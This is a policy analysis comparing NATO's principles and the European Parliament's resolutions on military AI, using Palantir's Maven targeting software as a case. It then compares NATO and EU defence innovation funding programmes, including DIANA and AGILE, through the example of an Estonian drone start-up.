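In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The software combines intelligence from many sources and can help staff identify targets. If it marked a vehicle in drone footage as a probable missile launcher and recommended a strike, a commander would then decide whether to attack.

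Under NATO's principles, the commander would have to follow humanitarian law, which means distinguishing military from civilian targets, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions. It would have to be clear who was responsible for the decision. The commander should be able to find out which images led to the recommendation, and testers should have tried the software on similar vehicles and terrain. Staff would need a way to switch the software off if it began to mark buses as launchers. Developers should have checked whether gaps in the training data made such errors more likely in some places.

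Parliament would not call Maven a lethal autonomous weapon when a person chooses the target and orders the attack, so the proposed ban would not affect that use. According to the European Science-Media Hub (2019), Parliament's position is that even automated and remotely operated systems fall outside the category.

The European Parliament's January 2021 resolution covers military AI in general. In it, Parliament warned of clear risks when people base decisions solely on data and recommendations from machines. It said operators must fully understand the situation, notice when circumstances change and be able to stop an attack. In 2022 Parliament added that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, a problem known as "automation bias". MEPs acknowledged that having a person in the loop to correct the system is not always feasible.

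How the commander uses the software therefore matters. A commander who approves 100 recommendations in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, and may check very little despite formally making every decision. The table compares how the two standards would probably apply to this case and two others.

| Use of the software | NATO's principles | Parliament's resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| An officer compares one recommendation with other intelligence, then orders a strike | Acceptable if the system is lawful, tested and understandable | Acceptable on similar conditions, plus independent audits |
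| An officer approves 100 recommendations in an hour | Unclear, because "appropriate" judgement and care has no fixed meaning | Doubtful, because the officer may be relying solely on the machine |
| The software sends targets to drones, which attack without anyone's approval | No outright ban, but the law and human responsibility still apply | Parliament wants a ban |

Parliament's standard seems stricter in the second case, but it is also imprecise. MEPs did not specify how long an officer must spend on a target or how much other evidence the officer needs. Two governments could both accept "meaningful human control" and still disagree about whether those 36 seconds are enough.

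The biggest practical difference for Maven is probably who checks the system. Because NATO bought it for its own command, the Review Board's self-assessment process should apply. If a national army bought the same software, that process would be voluntary. Parliament wants regular audits by an independent body in either case.

Parliament might also object to the supplier. In January 2021 it asked member states to review military AI supply chains and phase out any that could make them dependent on others. NATO's principles contain no such requirement.

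### Contacts between the two sides

NATO and Parliament have discussed common rules directly. Mircea Geoană, then NATO's Deputy Secretary General, spoke at the March 2021 hearings, about seven months before the alliance adopted its principles. According to NATO's published transcript, he called for a common framework for responsible AI, based on democratic values and the rule of law. He wanted NATO and the EU to develop ethical standards together, and encouraged MEPs to work with the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's technology committee.

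Some MEPs were less enthusiastic about rules. One said that the EU seemed "obsessed with the rules, instead of the results" and predicted that Russia and China would not follow its example. Another doubted that Russia would respect international agreements. Geoană replied that democracies still had enough economic and technological weight to shape global rules, and should also negotiate with countries that did not share their values. This is a reasonable argument for democracies to act together, but it does not address the worry that a rival could sign an agreement and then break it.

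The NATO Parliamentary Assembly later took a position between those of NATO and the European Parliament. In Resolution 495, adopted in Montréal on 25 November 2024, its members reaffirmed NATO's principles but also the need for an international convention "governing" the use of AI in lethal autonomous weapons (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024*, 2024). That wording could mean restrictions short of a ban. Members also insisted on human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

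The Assembly also asked for a structured dialogue with the EU to keep the two organisations' main AI documents aligned, "particularly regarding ethical standards". That would go further than the existing staff talks.

Parliament's view of NATO's principles is less clear. Its 2018 and January 2021 resolutions could not have cited the principles because they were adopted earlier. In the committee's version of the 2022 report, Parliament welcomed AI guidelines from bodies including the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, but did not list NATO among them. The list gave only examples, mostly about civilian AI, so the omission is not a criticism. The annual defence report of January 2026 does not cite the principles.

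None of these texts mentions NATO's principles. Another of Parliament's many resolutions may refer to them briefly, but the 2022 report would have been a natural place for a considered judgement on them.

### Are shared principles enough?

Supporters of the current approach can point out that humanitarian law already binds armed forces. NATO's principles help them apply that law to AI, and NATO can revise its guidance much faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. All the allies, including the United States, also work from the same principles, which should make it easier for their forces to use each other's systems. Geoană made a similar argument when he told MEPs that NATO introduces ethical values and common standards "by design" for all its members.

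Critics can reply that a shared list has limited value if each government judges its own compliance. In January 2021 the European Parliament warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons was outpacing common rules, because states keep their work secret and want the fastest and most effective means of attack. Voluntary commitments are most likely to fail when states are competing this way.

Elizabeth Minor, of the campaign group Article 36, argued for binding law at the March 2021 hearings. According to the European Parliament's record, she wanted a treaty that would ban certain weapons and require meaningful human control over others. Such a treaty would give governments a common standard for judging each other's conduct, and it would be harder for a later government to drop than a political commitment.

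Pieter Elands, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, argued that states cannot fully prohibit weapons without meaningful human control until they agree internationally on what the term means. Anja Dahlmann, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, suggested a minimum definition under which the operator must understand the situation and have options to intervene. She thought that combining binding law with more flexible standards might work better than a treaty alone.

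The European Defence Fund's funding rule is a partial answer to Elands, because EU legislators wrote meaningful human control into law without waiting for a worldwide definition. But refusing a grant is much easier than verifying what another country's software does in combat. Rivals may also refuse to sign a treaty, and Parliament acknowledged that states classify information about these weapons.

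The case for binding law seems strongest for weapons that attack people without human approval, because a treaty could at least set a recognisable limit. It seems weaker for software like Maven, where much of the danger comes from hurried or careless use. A treaty could require a human decision, but it could hardly specify how carefully an officer must think. Independent audits of the kind Parliament wants would probably reduce that danger more, and NATO could introduce them for its own systems without a treaty.

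## Do NATO's and the EU's innovation programmes complement or duplicate each other?

NATO and the EU both support small companies that develop AI and other emerging and disruptive technologies, and some of their help is nearly identical. Their funding differs more, because NATO's accelerator pays small grants to many companies from across the alliance, while the EU pays larger sums to fewer projects and restricts or excludes companies with American or British owners. A start-up with European owners can use both, but the EU's newest programme offers no fast track to companies that have done well in NATO's.

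### How DIANA works

The allies identify military priorities, and DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, turns them into public challenges that companies compete to solve. NATO listed ten challenges for the 2026 programme. AI fits most obviously into two, on unmanned systems and on "data assisted decision making", but a company could also use it to manage a power supply or detect radio jamming. DIANA groups companies by challenge, not by technology, so its headline figures do not show AI's share.

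NATO DIANA received 3,680 submissions for 2026 and chose 150 companies, about one in 25. The previous group had 73 companies, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope NATO’s Diana scheme will open doors*. DIANA opened its next call, for 2027, in June 2026. Universities, non-profit groups and companies from earlier years could not apply, according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

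Each company selected by NATO DIANA receives €100,000 and joins an accelerator site for six months. Mentors advise it on running a business and on defence procurement. DIANA counts 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres, where companies can try out their products. The strongest companies can receive up to €300,000 more in a second phase, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

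The last step is to find a military buyer. Sauli Eloranta of VTT, a Finnish research organisation, told Startups Magazine that DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service makes it easier for companies to reach NATO's market. Companies must still win orders from individual allies, because each ally decides what its own forces buy.

In 2026 DIANA also ran a separate challenge, "Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters", with a shorter route to users. According to DIANA, the challenge has no second phase and ends with demonstrations to Allied Command Operations, the command for which NATO bought Maven.

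The first-phase grants for all 150 companies in the 2026 group total €15 million. This is a small sum for an alliance of 32 countries, so many companies probably benefit more from the contacts and test centres than from the grant.

### How the NATO Innovation Fund invests

The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in young companies and invests in private venture funds. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, a policy brief for the Brussels School of Governance (Calcara, 2023), gives its size as €1 billion. Like any venture fund, it can lose money on most of its investments and still succeed if a few companies grow quickly.

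The NATO Innovation Fund's money comes from a group of allied governments, not from NATO's common budget. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 32 allies had joined. The United States, Canada, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia had stayed out.

The NATO Innovation Fund announced its first four direct investments in June 2024. One went to ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles. The others went to iCOMAT, Space Forge and Fractile, which designs AI chips. These three are British, and British companies cannot normally receive EU defence grants, but four investments are too few to show a pattern.

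### What the EU offers

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is much larger than either NATO scheme, with €7.3 billion for 2021–2027, or about €1 billion a year. It pays for joint research and development, normally by at least three organisations from three countries. This suits complex weapon systems that no single country could afford, but makes applying harder for a company with 20 employees, which has to find partners first.

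The EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), set up within the EDF in 2022, supports newcomers of this kind. It accounts for about 20% of the money the EDF commits each year, and offers research grants, a business accelerator, introductions to larger companies, hackathons and equity financing. The accelerator closely resembles DIANA's, and the equity financing serves much the same purpose as the NATO Innovation Fund.

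Calcara reported that the EDF sets aside 4–8% of its budget for emerging and disruptive technologies. This share includes technologies other than AI and excludes any AI in the EDF's larger projects, so it doesn't measure the fund's total spending on AI.

The newest programme is AGILE, which has €115 million and runs only in 2027. It aims to give armed forces usable products within one to three years, and a small company can apply alone. *Can AGILE boost the EU's defence readiness?* (Heinz, 2026) reported plans for 20 to 30 projects of €1–5 million each. An AGILE project could therefore receive 10 to 50 times as much as a company in DIANA's first phase. AGILE's budget is still less than 1% of the €13 billion that EU governments spent on defence research and development in 2024.

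The law lists AI among the most important technologies but reserves no share of the budget for it. By July 2028 the Commission must report how the money was divided between subjects, which should show how much went to AI.

### What MEPs changed in AGILE

The Commission proposed AGILE in March 2026. SEDE and the industry committee, ITRE, handled it jointly, with the Croatian social democrat Tonino Picula and the Latvian liberal Ivars Ijabs as rapporteurs. On 25 June the two committees adopted their position by 76 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to CDE Almería's *Los eurodiputados respaldan el nuevo programa de innovación en defensa*, which reproduces Parliament's press release.

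MEPs wanted AGILE to pay lump sums wherever possible, so that small companies would spend less time on accounts. They also wanted tighter control over the transfer of results to countries outside the programme. Negotiators included both in the text they agreed in July, published as the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026).

The agreed text only partly meets two other requests. MEPs wanted Ukraine to be able to buy any AGILE-supported product with its EU support loan, but under the text, manufacturers that have passed equivalent checks under AGILE "may" count as eligible. The committees also wanted an interim report in 2028 and a final evaluation later, according to the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*, a summary of their position. They wanted the interim report to cover AGILE's contribution to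 reducing strategic dependencies. The law requires only the 2028 report and does not list dependencies among the subjects it must cover.

Neither the same summary nor the press release mentions NATO or DIANA. Both are much shorter than the committees' full position, so this is weak evidence that MEPs ignored the alliance.

The agreed law mentions DIANA once, in a sentence saying that the programme "should also consider potential synergies" with NATO's innovation work, including DIANA, where relevant. The sentence was not in the Council of the EU's negotiating mandate of May 2026, so either MEPs or the negotiators added it afterwards. It has little force because it is in the introductory recitals, not the binding articles. The law also refers to NATO standards, as the Council's mandate did.

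Like the EDF, AGILE is barred from funding lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But the Council of the EU's text adds that checking compliance must not delay the programme or burden applicants unduly. Officials have about four months to process an application, so they might not look closely at how a targeting system works.

Parliament approved the law on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 12 October, completing the legislative process. *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek* (Şeker, 2026) reports that the first call for projects should open in early 2027.

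### An example: a start-up in Estonia

Suppose a company in Tallinn has 20 employees and Estonian owners. It has written AI software that guides a drone when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Estonia belongs to the EU, NATO and the NATO Innovation Fund, so every scheme is open to the company in principle.

The company might begin with DIANA, under a challenge such as 2026's "contested electromagnetic environments". It could test its software against real jammers and meet officers from several countries. If it reached the second phase, it would receive at most €400,000 in total, enough to pay a few engineers for a year. DIANA would take no shares, and the company would keep its intellectual property.

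The NATO Innovation Fund could then invest a larger sum, but the founders would have to give up part of the company. To get an EDF grant, they would probably need to apply with a drone manufacturer and other partners from at least two more countries.

AGILE could fund the step from a working prototype to a product. The company would submit a proposal and a short summary, and declare that it met the ownership rules. The Commission could select the project based on that declaration, but would pay only after completing its checks. A grant could cover all eligible costs, including those of work that began up to three months before the call closed. AGILE could not pay for work that DIANA had already fully financed, but it could fund the next stage.

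The founders would own the results. However, for three years after the final payment, they would need national authorities' approval to sell the results, or license them exclusively, to a buyer from most non-EU countries. They would also have to notify the Commission. If a sale harmed EU security interests, they would have to repay the grant.

AGILE's biggest advantage over DIANA may come when a government buys the product. The law treats a government's purchase of an AGILE-supported product as part of a cooperative research programme, and EU law exempts such purchases from the usual procedures for defence contracts. The Estonian defence ministry could therefore buy the software without a normal tender. The exemption relies on a related amendment to the EU's defence procurement directive, and it does not oblige any ministry to buy.

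### The same start-up with American owners

Now suppose a company in Boston bought the start-up last year, but the engineers and the software are still in Tallinn. DIANA should still be open to the start-up, because the United States is an ally. The NATO Innovation Fund could probably still invest, although a venture fund has little reason to buy shares in another company's subsidiary.

The EDF would be harder to join. A company under foreign control can take part only if the government of the country where it is based approves guarantees. These must ensure, for example, that the owner cannot restrict the project or obtain sensitive information from it.

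AGILE would reject the company outright. An interim evaluation of the EDF had found that arranging such guarantees took too much time and paperwork, so the Council of the EU's text allows no exceptions. A British owner would cause the same problem, but a Norwegian owner might not, since the law lets Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Ukraine join the programme.

The important test is control, which the law defines as "decisive influence" over the company. An American investor with a small stake would not normally disqualify the start-up, but one who could dictate its strategy would.

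Moving the company to Europe would not help either. AGILE can cover a foreign-based company's relocation costs only if it is already under European control. Estonian founders who had registered their business in Delaware could get EU support to move it home, but the Boston company's subsidiary could not qualify unless its owner sold control.

| | DIANA | NATO Innovation Fund | European Defence Fund | AGILE |
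|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian owners | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible, normally with partners | Eligible alone |
| American or British owners | Eligible | Probably eligible | Only with guarantees | Excluded |
| Money | €100,000, then up to €300,000 | Investment in return for shares | Grant for joint research or development | Grant of about €1–5 million |
| Intellectual property | Stays with the company | Stays with the company, which the fund partly owns | Stays with the company, with limits on foreign control | Stays with the company, with limits on foreign control and some transfers |
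| Path to a contract | Rapid Adoption Service | No set route | Depends on interest from governments | Governments can buy without the usual tender |

The EU justifies these restrictions on the grounds that a foreign owner or its government could block the export or use of a weapon that European taxpayers had paid for. According to the law, ending the exception would also hardly change the number of eligible companies. This may be true of small defence companies in general, but it seems less certain for AI, where young companies often need a lot of capital and American investors have more of it than European ones.

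### Is there too much overlap?

Calcara compared NATO's and the EU's innovation programmes in March 2023 and found them "strikingly similar". They covered nearly the same technologies, courted the same commercial companies and relied on public venture capital. Calcara thought it was too early to tell whether the programmes worked, and did not accuse either organisation of wasteful duplication.

The brief even recommends some competition between the EU and NATO. Most start-ups fail and nobody can reliably predict which will succeed, so Calcara wanted both to be free to back rival groups of companies, and sometimes the same group.

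That argument is stronger for investment than for other kinds of support, because two funds that choose different companies spread their risk. When two accelerators teach the same founders how to sell to a defence ministry, they mostly duplicate each other's spending, and taxpayers in 23 countries contribute to both. Founders also lose time on separate applications with different rules.

The best reply to the charge of duplication is that neither organisation could take over the other's work. DIANA can support Canadian and Turkish companies but not Austrian or Irish ones, and the reverse is true for the EU. The difference in grant size also allows a rough division of labour, with DIANA paying for early tests and AGILE for a finished product, although DIANA looks for mature technology too.

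The programmes' purposes can also conflict. NATO DIANA promises companies "exposure to the defence ecosystems of all 32 NATO members" and introductions to investors. AGILE aims to reduce Europe's dependence on countries outside the programme, including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. If the Estonian founders sold a controlling stake to an American investor they met through DIANA, they would lose access to AGILE. This seems a more serious problem than two accelerators offering similar training.

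EU and NATO officials compare these programmes in their staff talks, but more practical cooperation is possible. Calcara suggested opening DIANA's accelerator sites to EU-funded projects so the EU would not have to build its own. The AGILE law goes further and lets the Commission run joint calls for projects with international organisations. A joint call with NATO therefore looks legally possible, but AGILE's ownership rules would apply, and the dispute between Cyprus and Türkiye could make an agreement difficult.

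More modestly, the Commission could give successful DIANA companies a faster way to apply to AGILE. The law already suggests such fast tracks between AGILE and the EU's own innovation schemes, but it calls only for synergies with DIANA to be considered. The Commission does not have to examine in its 2028 report whether any were found.
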